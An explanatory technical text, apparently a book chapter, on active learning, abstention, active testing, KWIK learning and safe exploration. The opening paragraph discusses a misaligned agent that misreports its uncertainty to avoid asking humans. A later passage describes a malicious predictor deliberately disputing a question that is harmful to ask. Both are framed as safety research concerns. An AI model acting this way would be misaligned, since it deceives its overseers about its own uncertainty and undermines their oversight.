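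The third objection is that a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its developers', would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would, but he intends his approach to be part of training, not a way to catch such agents after deployment. The goal is for the agent to remain uncertain about its true objective, so that it has a reason to ask. Whether training can produce that uncertainty is an open question. Even an agent that isn't deceptive may fail to ask, as when the CoinRun agent headed for the wall without asking about the coin.

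Developers can have separate software decide when to stop an agent, so that the decision doesn't depend on the agent's own report. SeqRejectron does this by comparing the base policy with its validators. But if the validators learned the same wrong goal from the same data, they will agree with the agent, and the agent will continue.

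## Choosing which new data to label

New data can separate validators that share a wrong goal, and new labels can separate rules that fit the same training set. Each label takes a person's time, so the choice of inputs matters. In active learning, the learner makes that choice.

In the one-number example, training labels are negative up to 0.40 and positive from 0.55 to 1, and deployment inputs lie evenly between 0 and 2. If the rule is a threshold, the learner can ask for the label at 0.475, the middle of the gap. Either answer halves the gap, and four labels chosen this way shrink it from 0.15 to less than 0.01. Labelling deployment inputs at random would take roughly 400 labels to do the same, since only one in 13 initially falls in the gap.

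If the rule is an interval, those four labels settle only about 7% of deployment inputs, because the upper end is still unknown. A single label at 2 can settle far more. If it is positive, everything from 0.55 to 2 is positive, including the half of deployment inputs that lie above 1. If it is negative, the interval ends between 1 and 2, and seven more labels locate the end to within 0.01.

### Asking only where the rules disagree

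Cohn, Atlas and Ladner described a general version of this method in 1994. It goes through unlabelled inputs one at a time:

1. Keep every rule in the hypothesis class that fits all the labels so far.
2. If these rules all give the next input the same label, accept that label without asking.
3. If they disagree, ask a person for the label and discard the rules that got it wrong.

A perfect selective classifier uses this test to decide when to abstain. The labels accepted in step 2 are therefore correct under the same assumptions, and the learner requests labels for exactly the inputs on which it would otherwise abstain.

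Later analysis, much of it by Steve Hanneke, shows when this saves labels. It uses the disagreement coefficient $\Theta$, here for a single distribution. Suppose every surviving rule errs on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs. The rules then disagree on at most a fraction $\Theta r$. To halve $r$, the learner needs rules that err on less than $1/(2\Theta)$ of the inputs inside that region, which takes on the order of $\Theta d$ labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension. Reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings, so the total is of order

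$$\Theta\, d \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \quad \text{instead of} \quad d/\varepsilon$$

for random labels, leaving out smaller factors. For thresholds, where $\Theta$ is 2 and $d$ is 1, an error rate of 0.1% takes on the order of 20 labels instead of 1,000.

The saving disappears when $\Theta$ is large. Suppose all the labels so far are negative, and the positive interval covers 0.1% of inputs but could be anywhere. For almost any new input, some rule consistent with those labels classifies it as positive, so the learner requests a label for nearly every input. It needs about 1,000 labels to find one positive example, about as many as it would need with random labelling.

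The method also fails if labels are wrong or the labelling rule has changed since training. One wrong label can eliminate the true rule. If the rule has changed, as it had between California and Puerto Rico, the old labels eliminate the new rule from the start. The remaining rules may then agree on inputs where they are all wrong, and the learner never selects those inputs for labelling. Labelling a few inputs at random guards against this, though some of those labels will provide no new information.

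### Why uncertainty is a poor guide

Nobody can list all the rules a large network could learn that still fit the labeled data, so developers often request labels for the inputs on which the model is least confident. This ignores most of what makes a label useful: how common similar inputs are in use, how much harm errors on them would cause, and how well the model can apply what it learns from the labeled input to similar ones.

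Suppose a hospital has the budget to label 20 scans of one kind. The table gives invented figures for four kinds, using a loss of 0.1 for a harmless mix-up and 10 for a dangerous error.

| Kind of scan | Model's confidence | Share of scans in use | Error rate before and after 20 labels | Cost of an error | Cost saved per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 50% | 5% | 50% → 50% | 10 | 0 |
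| Cyst or scar, neither needing treatment | 60% | 20% | 40% → 20% | 0.1 | 4 |
| Patient with a rare implant | 70% | 0.1% | 30% → 0% | 10 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar type of tumour | 80% | 10% | 20% → 10% | 10 | 100 |

A learner guided by uncertainty would use all 20 labels on blurred scans and gain nothing. The best scans to label are the kind on which the model is most confident. The model in this example is calibrated, but under a real shift a model may be confidently wrong, like the liver-tumour network that gave a probability of about 0.98 to the wrong tissue. An uncertainty rule would then skip the scans with the worst errors.

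A hospital would have to forecast the error rates after labelling, and making those forecasts is much of the difficulty of active learning.

### Labels that teach the model nothing

Real datasets also contain examples like the blurred scans. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of choosing examples for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about pictures. They used five models and four datasets, started with between 5% and 50% of the examples labelled, and added 10% at a time. Some methods picked the examples the model was least confident about, while others picked examples on which versions of a network disagreed or examples unlike those already labelled. The eight methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse.

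To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on each full dataset and tracked the probability it gave to the correct answer. For 25% to 30% of examples, that probability stayed low throughout training. Few of these examples were labelling errors. In a sample of 100 from each of two datasets, every one belonged to a recognisable group. Some questions required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), some required outside knowledge, and some had several right answers ("What is on the shelf?" for a shelf holding many things). They call such groups collective outliers.

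The active learning methods picked these examples early and moved on to learnable ones only as the supply ran down. Different methods selected them for different reasons: the model's confidence on them was low, its versions gave different predictions, or they looked different from the rest of the data. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed the half of the pool that was hardest to learn, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random choice. Removing only the hardest quarter or tenth helped less.

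This identifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because finding the outliers required labels for the whole pool. Whether an example is an outlier also depends on the model. For example, a question about text in an image is no longer an outlier if the model can read. On VQA-2, a standard dataset with about 400,000 training examples, any selection method had little to gain, because a model trained on half of the data improved by only 2 percentage points when it received the other half.

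### Measuring information about the inputs in use

Another response is to change what the learner tries to find out. A popular score called BALD measures how much a label would reveal about the model's parameters. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose measuring how much it would reveal about the labels of inputs the model will meet in use. Their score, the expected predictive information gain, is

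$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p^*}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[H(y_* \mid x_*) - H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the candidate, $y$ is its unknown label, and $x_*$ is a random deployment input with label $y_*$. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the label is certain and 1 when two labels are equally likely. The learner averages over its predictions for $y$, so it can compute the score before requesting the label. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to work by David MacKay in 1992.

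In the one-number example, suppose the learner thinks the lower boundary is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.40 and 0.55, and gives even odds that the inputs above 1 are all positive or all negative. A label at either 0.475 or 2 would rule out half of the learner's probability over possible rules, so BALD gives both a score of 1 bit. The label at 2 removes 1 bit of uncertainty from half of all deployment inputs, for an EPIG of 0.5. The label at 0.475 removes an average of 0.36 bits from 7.5% of them, for an EPIG of 0.027. The label at 2 would still have the higher EPIG unless the learner gave less than about a 0.6% chance that the inputs above 1 are negative. A learner that has assumed a threshold gives that possibility no chance, so a label at 2 has an EPIG of zero.

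BALD can fail even when the candidates come from the deployment distribution. In an experiment with points in a plane, it favoured the most extreme points, and its accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew, because larger pools contain points that are more extreme. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. In another test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers, and every other digit had the label "neither". EPIG's advantage over BALD was largest in this test. EPIG kept most of that advantage when Bickford Smith and colleagues replaced the deployment inputs in its formula with inputs from the mixed pool.

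A hospital could use EPIG when privacy rules stop outsiders from labelling its scans. The formula uses the hospital's unlabelled scans only as targets, so the candidates for labelling can come from elsewhere.

EPIG handles irrelevant data better than unlearnable data. If the model expects that labelling a blurred scan would not improve its predictions on other scans, the scan's score is close to zero. But if the model wrongly expects that labelling one question about text will help with the next, EPIG will keep selecting such questions, particularly if they are common in use. Bickford Smith and colleagues cite the visual question answering result but did not test EPIG on that task. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also does not account for how a label would improve the model's hyperparameters. In many models, these settings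 determine how much a label affects predictions on other inputs.

*Causal-EPIG* (2025) adapts the method to estimating treatment effects. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to tabular foundation models, which read labelled rows as part of their input and need no retraining. To score a candidate row, this version adds the row to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target rows change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change any of those predictions.

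### Labelling to improve abstention

Most active learning aims to make a model accurate across all inputs. A system that may abstain also needs a good confidence score, and the labels that most improve accuracy may not be the ones that most improve that score. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) combines active learning with abstention. Its system starts with a trained classifier, the full set of unlabelled inputs from a shifted source, and a limit of perhaps a few hundred labels. It chooses which of those inputs to have labelled, then answers or abstains on the rest.

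The obvious approaches failed in opposite ways. A network trained on handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate on them but 24.7% accurate on photographs of house numbers. The researchers then obtained labels for 100 of the photographs. The table shows the accuracy on all remaining images, the rate of misclassified images with a confidence of 1, and the average accuracy over all levels of coverage.

| How the system used 100 labels | Accuracy | Wrong with a confidence of 1 | Average over coverage levels |
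|---|---|---|---|
| Images with the smallest margin | 58.1% | 13.2% | 76.8% |
| Images chosen for variety | 32.7% | 0.04% | 48.8% |
| ASPEST | 71.8% | 0.1% | 88.8% |

Training on uncertain images improved accuracy but made the network overconfident, while varied images left it well behaved and usually wrong. ASPEST also labels uncertain images, but adds two steps to limit overconfidence:

1. Make five copies of the classifier and train each a little further on the original data, in a different random order. Save the predictions of each copy at regular intervals and average them all. This average is the checkpoint ensemble.
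2. Ask for labels on the inputs where the ensemble's two highest probabilities are closest. Spend a tenth of the budget.
3. Discard the old average. Train each copy on the new labels and the original data together, and build a new average along the way.
4. Take inputs to which the ensemble gives a confidence of at least 0.9 but less than 1, and train each copy to reproduce the ensemble's probabilities on a random sample of them. This step is called self-training.
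5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget runs out after ten rounds. The final average supplies both the answers and the confidence scores.

In step 4, the copies learn the whole set of probabilities, such as 92% for one digit and 5% for another. Training them on only the top answer would push them toward 100% confidence in answers that may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues compared ASPEST with 14 combinations of existing methods on eight shifts in images, text and tables, and ASPEST performed best on all eight. The table gives the largest share of the remaining inputs that each system could answer while keeping the stated accuracy. The two comparison columns use an ordinary ensemble of five networks, trained on labels for either randomly chosen inputs or small-margin inputs.

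| New data | Labels | Accuracy kept | Ensemble, random labels | Ensemble, small margins | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 100 | 90% | 24.7% | 21.6% | 52.1% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 90% | 83.7% | 92.8% | 98.7% |
| Small photographs from a new source | 2,000 | 90% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 66.8% |
| Clip art, after training on photographs | 500 | 80% | 30.8% | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Product reviews by new customers | 500 | 80% | 34.4% | 33.4% | 38.4% |
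| Unusual products in a sales table | 500 | 80% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 77.9% |

The labels themselves made a large difference on house numbers. Without them, the original classifier could answer only 0.1% of images at 90% accuracy, and even a perfect ranking of its answers would have raised that to 27%. With 1,000 labels, people had to handle about 1,300 of the 26,000 images, including both the ones they labelled and the ones on which ASPEST abstained.

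Choosing carefully which data to label helped less than one might expect. With 100 labels on house numbers, the ensemble did slightly worse with small-margin images than with random ones, probably because the margins of a model that is wrong three times in four are a poor guide to which images are informative. Careful choice helped once the model had improved. Most of ASPEST's gain with 100 labels came from self-training. Without it, ASPEST's average accuracy over coverage levels fell from 88.8% to 78.1%, about the same as the ordinary ensemble's.

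Chen and colleagues used the true labels to set the threshold for each coverage figure. A user would have to set it without them. The labels ASPEST has already collected can't be used to set the threshold, because they come from the inputs on which the model was least confident, and the model has since been trained on them.

### How choosing the data biases accuracy estimates

Suppose a model is uncertain about 2,000 of 10,000 new scans, and is wrong on 40% of those and 5% of the other 8,000. Its true error rate is 12%. If a hospital labels 50 scans from each group, it should expect 20 errors among the uncertain scans and 2.5 among the rest. Dividing the total errors by the 100 labeled scans gives an error rate of 22.5%, almost twice the true figure.

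Weighting removes the bias. Each labelled scan from the uncertain group stands for 40 scans and each of the others for 160, so the estimate is

$$\frac{20 \times 40 + 2.5 \times 160}{10{,}000} = 12\%.$$

The weighted estimate is also more precise than one from 100 random labels, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points instead of 3.2. Random labelling would need about a third more labels to match it.

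Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a tester who picks inputs one by one and may use earlier labels to choose later ones. With $N$ inputs in the pool and $M$ labels, the estimate is the average of the labelled losses, each multiplied by

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{u_m - q_m}{q_m},$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the tester picked the $m$-th input at that step, and $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability it would have had if the tester had chosen at random among the remaining inputs. An input that was unlikely to be picked gets a larger weight. If the tester does choose at random, $q_m$ equals $u_m$ and all the weights are 1. They are also all 1 if the tester labels the whole pool.

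The estimate is unbiased only if every unlabelled input has some chance of being selected. A method that always picks the input with the smallest margin gives the other inputs no chance, and no weighting can recover the model's losses on them. Picking an input at random some of the time fixes this. The weighting also works only if the model was not trained on the selected labels. A model trained on them will do better on those inputs than on similar ones, so a developer needs separate labels to measure the retrained model.

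Farquhar and colleagues found the same correction less useful in training. It helped linear regression but could make neural networks worse, because the bias towards informative examples had helped to regularise them.

### Labels bought to measure a model

Active testing chooses which data to label to estimate the error of a fixed model. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this requires different labels from active learning. The model could learn nothing from the blurred scans in the earlier table, but they matter a lot to its error rate because they make up 5% of scans and the model gets half of them wrong.

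Ideally, the tester would pick each input with a probability proportional to the model's loss on it. Each loss divided by its selection probability would then be the same number, so one label would be enough to calculate the exact average loss. The tester doesn't know the losses before labeling, so a second model, the surrogate, predicts them. The model under test is a poor surrogate for itself because it predicts a low loss where it is confidently wrong. For one network trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, choosing inputs by the network's own uncertainty gave worse estimates than choosing them at random, while using a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as the surrogate gave the best estimates. On larger image datasets, with an ensemble as the surrogate, Kossen and colleagues needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random testing.

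A surrogate can also produce the estimate itself. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool and uses new labels only to improve the surrogate. The researchers tested this under a deliberate shift, with a network trained without the digit 7 and a pool of 60,000 images that included it. Their selection rule first concentrated on 7s, then moved on once the surrogate had learned how the network handled them. This gave more accurate estimates than weighted labels did, but the estimates are not guaranteed to be unbiased. Without retraining, the surrogate never learned about 7s, and both methods did badly.

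Retraining a surrogate takes a lot of computation when it is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead used a smaller model as the surrogate, put a few labelled examples in its prompt, and then left it unchanged. A model with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of one ten times its size. On four text classification tasks, the error of the weighted estimate was 32% lower on average than when the examples to label were chosen at random. Computing the estimate directly from the surrogate's predictions, as in the 2022 method, was usually less accurate, since a surrogate that uses less computation makes more mistakes.

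One test went badly because of wrong labels. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 examples in a set of film reviews on which the large model had the highest loss, and found that 75% were mislabelled. A capable surrogate predicts that the model will be right on mislabelled examples, so the tester rarely picks them, and when it does, it gives their large loss a large weight. Removing the examples with the highest losses solved the problem.

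The same weakness is worse when models write out their answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that weighted estimates were no better in this setting than estimates from randomly chosen labels. The surrogate was often confident in an answer where the larger model was not, and a few heavily weighted questions dominated the result. The paper's alternative resembles the hospital example. A smaller model answers each question ten times, and the tester sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The tester then assigns somewhat more labels to the groups with less agreement and picks questions at random within each group.

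On four benchmarks, with models including the GPT-5.4 series, the method matched the precision of random testing with 22.9% fewer labels on average. Apart from rounding, the rule for dividing the budget never gives one group more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another. The method therefore stays close to random sampling, which limits both the labels a good surrogate can save and the damage a bad one can do.

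## Combining caution with data collection

Active learning usually assumes that someone can label any input the learner picks, but an agent often has to try an action before it can learn about it. A cautious agent avoids the actions it knows least about. The delivery robot that plans with a pessimistic model keeps to its usual route, so it never collects data on the shortcut and can't learn whether there is a staircase on it.

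Abstaining helps a model collect the data it lacks when it leads to a label. When a tumour detector abstains on a tissue patch, a pathologist examines the patch, and the diagnosis can go into the next training set. When a dosing system withholds a drug and falls back on standard care, doctors see how the patient does on standard care but not what the drug would have done.

### Learning that "knows what it knows"

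*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners that receive a label each time they abstain. It is motivated by agents whose actions determine which data they see. In its example, an agent repeatedly crosses a road network and wants the lowest-cost of three paths. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent tries the middle path, which costs 13, and learns that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and a road with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these data and predict a cost of 14 for each of the other two paths. An agent that adopts those weights takes the middle path forever, although the top path actually costs 12.

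A better learner works out which costs the data determine. The bottom path includes a road with features (0, 1, 1), which is (1, 1, 1) minus (1, 0, 0), so that road must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, and the bottom path costs 14. Khani and colleagues' parser uses the same cancellation. The top path includes a road with features (0, 0, 1), which no combination of the observed roads produces. The agent therefore has a reason to try the top path, and finds that it is the cheapest. With $d$ features, an agent that reasons this way takes a needlessly expensive path at most $d$ times.

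The general framework is called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The environment picks a true rule $h^*$ from a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$ and presents inputs one at a time, in any order.

1. For each input, the learner returns either a prediction or "don't know".
2. Every prediction must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. A single worse prediction makes the whole run a failure.
3. After a "don't know", the learner sees the label, which may be noisy.

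A run must fail with probability at most $\delta$, and the number of "don't know" answers must stay below a bound $B(\varepsilon, \delta)$, which should grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Because an adversary may choose the inputs, the guarantee holds under any covariate shift, including one the learner causes by its own actions.

For a finite class and correct labels, the simplest KWIK algorithm is Cohn, Atlas and Ladner's method, except that it outputs "don't know" where their method requests a label. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so the algorithm outputs it at most $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$ times.

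Li and colleagues illustrate this with the example of a bar. One regular starts a fight whenever he comes, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is. With 20 regulars there are 380 possible pairs, so a learner can predict whether there will be a fight after answering "don't know" at most 379 times. Memorising the outcome for each possible group of regulars could take more than a million such answers.

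### The price of never being wrong

With 100 candidate rules, the algorithm may return "don't know" 99 times. Suppose exactly one of 100 machines is faulty, and each rule names a different machine. If the faulty machine comes last, the learner has to return "don't know" for all 99 before it. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can predict that every machine is sound until it reaches the faulty one, so it makes only one mistake. For any class of 100 rules, a learner that follows the majority of the rules still consistent with the data makes at most 6 mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half of them.

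The gap can be much larger. Some rules require every feature in a particular subset of $n$ yes-or-no features to be "yes". A learner that may err can learn such a rule with at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "don't know" answers. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million "don't know" answers.

Allowing even one mistake helps a great deal, as Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. With 100 rules, their learner counts how many rules are in the minority on each input. If there are at least 10, it returns "don't know", and the label then eliminates at least 10 rules. If there are fewer than 10, it follows the majority. Should the majority be wrong, fewer than 10 rules survive, and the learner can finish without another mistake. This takes at most 20 "don't know"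 answers, and adjusting the cut-off along the way reduces the number to about $\sqrt{2|\mathcal{H}|}$, or 14. The problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, when you have only two eggs to break. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the bound is

$$(k+1)\,|\mathcal{H}|^{1/(k+1)}.$$

Whether to accept that one mistake depends on how much harm it could do. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as roughly the case where an error carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one. In Chow's terms, the system may answer only when the chance of error is zero. That rule is sensible for a power grid that one error could destroy, but too cautious for sorting customer requests.

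Noise further increases the number of observations needed. To estimate the probability of a single event to within $\varepsilon$, a KWIK learner needs about $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ observations, which is 738 when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 0.05. For weighted sums of $d$ features, noise raises the bound on observations from $d$ to the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10 million instead of 10. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) gives an algorithm that needs fewer samples.

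### Why AI safety researchers took up KWIK

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, listed eight research problems in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. One is to detect when the training data do not settle the right answer. They consider this essentially the same technical problem as the one Amodei and colleagues described that year. They wanted guarantees that a system would eventually make no significant mistakes. Conformal prediction did not meet this standard, because sets that contain the truth 95% of the time still permit a disastrous error. Most active learning assumed that new inputs come from a fixed distribution, which is false if, for example, an army starts to disguise its tanks once it learns that a tank detector is in use. KWIK makes no such assumption and, under its own conditions,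 allows no errors.

KWIK also avoids a problem with letting a learner invent its own questions. *reliable prediction*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that active learners may ask people strange questions instead of informative ones. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* considers a worse possibility, in which a system combines several predictors of human answers, one good and another malicious. If the system puts disputed questions to a person, the malicious predictor could deliberately dispute a question that is harmful to ask. The proposed scheme asks only about questions that come up in ordinary use, so the malicious predictor has to wait for a suitable one. However, a dispute may then arise when there is no time to ask. As a partial remedy, the post suggests forecasting which questions are coming and settling disputes about them early, using a search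 too weak for the malicious predictor to exploit.

The hypothesis class was the obstacle to using KWIK learning this way. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, explains that KWIK learning works for small finite sets of rules and for linear rules with few dimensions. With large neural networks, a KWIK learner would return "don't know" on nearly every new input, as does a method that requires exact agreement across the version space.

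The class must also contain the true rule. If it doesn't, the definition still limits how often the learner may return "don't know", but no longer requires its answers to be right. As in active learning, the learner may then never ask for the label that would prove it wrong. Li and colleagues left this problem open. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the requirement, but learning can then be far slower even on simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions even for linear rules.

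The MIRI talk outlines another way to weaken the requirement. Let $Q(f)$ be the probability the system gives to a rule $f$ at the start, and let $P(f)$ be the probability a better-informed observer would give it. Suppose that for some known $k$ and every rule,

$$Q(f) \geq \frac{1}{k}P(f).$$

Adding this up over all the rules under which an action would be harmful shows that the observer's probability of harm is at most $k$ times the system's. If $k$ is 100 and people will accept a 0.1% risk, the system should act only when its own estimate is below 0.001%. The talk reports promising initial results, but someone has to justify the value of $k$, and a large $k$ makes the system abstain often.

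### When abstaining brings no label

KWIK cannot help the dosing system, because nobody can tell it what the withheld drug would have done. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) analyses an agent in this position. The agent already has a policy that works in familiar conditions. At each step it sees an input $x$ and either commits (follows the policy) or abstains (takes a safe fallback with a reward of 0). Committing earns a reward $r(x)$ that is at most 1 but has no lower bound. The agent observes a noisy version of $r(x)$ only if it commits.

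The most familiar input is at the origin, where committing is known to be beneficial, and an input's distance from the origin, $\lVert x \rVert$, measures how unfamiliar it is. Rewards change gradually:

$$|r(x) - r(x')| \leq L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Two impossibility results show how much caution is necessary and how much it can help. Suppose the reward is $1 - L\lVert x \rVert$ and very distant inputs are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Then any agent that commits on its first input without checking how unfamiliar that input is has infinite expected loss. Standard algorithms for such problems do this because they begin by trying every action.

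Suppose instead that a run has $T$ steps and every input is at distance $T$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 steps, the reward for committing could be 1 everywhere or −999 everywhere. An agent that never commits misses out on a total reward of 1,000 in the good case, but committing even once loses 999 in the bad case. The agent can't find out which case it is in without risking that loss.

Their algorithm explores only where a mistake is affordable:

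1. Abstain on every input farther than about $\ln T$ from the origin.
2. Divide the region inside that radius into small cubes with sides of length $w = T^{-1/(n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions.
3. Commit on inputs in each cube and keep the average reward $\hat{\mu}$.
4. Stop committing in a cube for good once $\hat{\mu} + \gamma + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$. The margin $\gamma$ allows for noise and shrinks as the cube supplies more data, and the last term is the most that the reward can vary within the cube.

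For a run of a million steps, the radius is 13.8. If $L = 1$, the worst single mistake inside it loses the agent about 14 of the million it could earn. "Safe to explore" therefore means that mistakes can still do harm, but only a little compared with what the agent could earn. Longer runs have a larger radius because they leave more time to make up for a loss, but doubling the number of steps adds only 0.7. The radius does not expand as the agent learns.

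Regret here is the reward the agent loses compared with making the best choice at every step. Its expected value is at most of the order of

$$T\,q_T + (\sigma^2 + L)\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,T^{1 - 1/(n+2)},$$

where $q_T$ is the share of inputs at least $\ln T$ from the origin and $\sigma$ measures the noise. For any fixed distribution of inputs, both terms grow more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

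As with asking a mentor, that can take a very long time. With one dimension and $L + \sigma^2$ and the hidden constants set to 1, the second term for a million steps is 1.9 million. An agent that always abstains loses at most a million, so the bound is uninformative. For $10^{12}$ steps, the term falls to 8% of $T$. With 10 dimensions and a million steps, the region contains more than $10^{16}$ cubes, so the agent cannot learn about most of them.

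The algorithm did much better than its bound in simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 steps. When the reward fell with distance and distant inputs were common, a standard exploring algorithm did very badly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. When distant inputs were rare, the standard algorithm also did well. The data came from the model the theorem assumes, so these tests show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but they don't measure how often those assumptions hold.

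The assumption of gradual change is the most doubtful one for the dosing system. A drug may be harmless up to some dose and toxic just above it. $L$ is then very large, and evidence from nearby doses is of little use. The agent also has to know $L$ and the noise level in advance. Plaut adds that the agent never updates its policy, although the rewards it collects could help improve the policy. The agent also doesn't use what it learns in one cube to judge the next. Liaw and Plaut suggest that when the agent finds a cube beneficial, this could justify expanding the region around it.

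### R-max and SafeOpt

Like MOReL, R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) divides states into known and unknown, but it treats the unknown ones as if they offered the highest possible reward. The agent therefore heads towards them, and either earns a high reward or learns something. Li and colleagues explain that this limits the number of steps on which the agent does much worse than it could, and that any KWIK learner can supply the division into known and unknown.

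A delivery robot using R-max would try the shortcut as soon as it could. Under R-max's guarantee, a fall down a staircase would count as one of a limited number of bad steps, which makes sense only if someone rescues the robot afterward. The robot might also need many more trips before it treated the shortcut as known, because estimating one probability to within 0.05 can take 738 observations.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few settings known to be safe and works outwards. An engineer might use it to tune a drone's controller without crashing the drone. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), every setting the algorithm tries must have a performance $f(x)$ of at least $h$, and the algorithm needs a known limit $L$ on how fast performance changes and at least one safe setting to start from.

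A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for each setting, supplies a confidence interval. As *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) describes, the interval extends $\beta^{1/2}$ standard deviations either side of the estimate, where $\beta$ controls how cautious the algorithm is. If $\ell_t(x')$ is the lower end of the interval at a setting $x'$ and $d$ is the distance between settings, the new safe set is

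$$S_t = \{x : \ell_t(x') - L\,d(x, x') \geq h \text{ for some } x' \in S_{t-1}\}.$$

Suppose $h = 0$ and $L = 2$, and performance at a setting of 5 is at least 3. Performance then cannot drop below 0 within 1.5 of that setting, so every setting from 3.5 to 6.5 is safe. If the engineer tests 6.5 and finds that performance there is at least 1, the safe set extends to 7.

At each step, SafeOpt considers settings that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, and tests the one with the widest confidence interval. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set, so the algorithm tends to explore there.

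SafeOpt cannot cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones beyond it. If settings near 8 would crash the drone, SafeOpt never tries 10, even if 10 is the best setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) therefore defines the goal as the best setting within the largest safe set that the algorithm can reach from its starting point.

Engineers rarely know $L$. The quadrotor version doesn't use it, and instead counts a setting as safe if the lower end of its confidence interval is above the threshold. The drone's safety then depends on the statistical model being right about untested settings. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that many common versions of that model already assume gradual change, so the assumption is still there, but implicit.

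| Method | Response to unfamiliar inputs | Assumed cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK | Ask for the label | Unacceptable at any frequency |
| R-max | Try them | Limited, and the agent can always recover |
| SafeOpt | Test them only if nearby results imply they are safe | Unacceptable below a set level of performance |
| Liaw and Plaut | Act if they are close enough to familiar inputs | Grows gradually with distance, and small losses are acceptable |

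If a designer picked the wrong row, R-max would wreck the drone, or SafeOpt would waste months on caution that a video game doesn't need, since the game can be restarted after a failure.

### Atomic simulation

Some fields avoid much of the conflict because they can collect data without risk. To simulate how a material melts or cracks, chemists need the force on every atom at each time step. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate them. A simulation soon reaches arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data, and wrong forces from the network can then push it towards arrangements that could never occur.

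DP-GEN, a program for building such models, repeats a cycle of exploring, labelling and training. It trains several networks, typically four, on the same data from different random starting points. One of them runs the simulation, and the program compares all their forces. If $F_i$ is a network's predicted force on atom $i$ and angle brackets denote an average over the networks, the disagreement is

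$$\epsilon = \max_i \sqrt{\left\langle \lVert F_i - \langle F_i \rangle \rVert^2 \right\rangle}.$$

The maximum matters because one badly predicted atom can ruin a simulation of thousands.

The user sets two thresholds, for example 0.05 and 0.15 electronvolts per ångström (a unit of force at the atomic scale). Suppose the networks' force predictions differ for only one atom, along one direction.

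| Four predicted forces | Disagreement | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 1.04, 0.96, 1.00 | 0.03 | Treats the prediction as accurate |
| 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.14 | Makes the arrangement a candidate for exact calculation |
| 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0.71 | Discards the arrangement |

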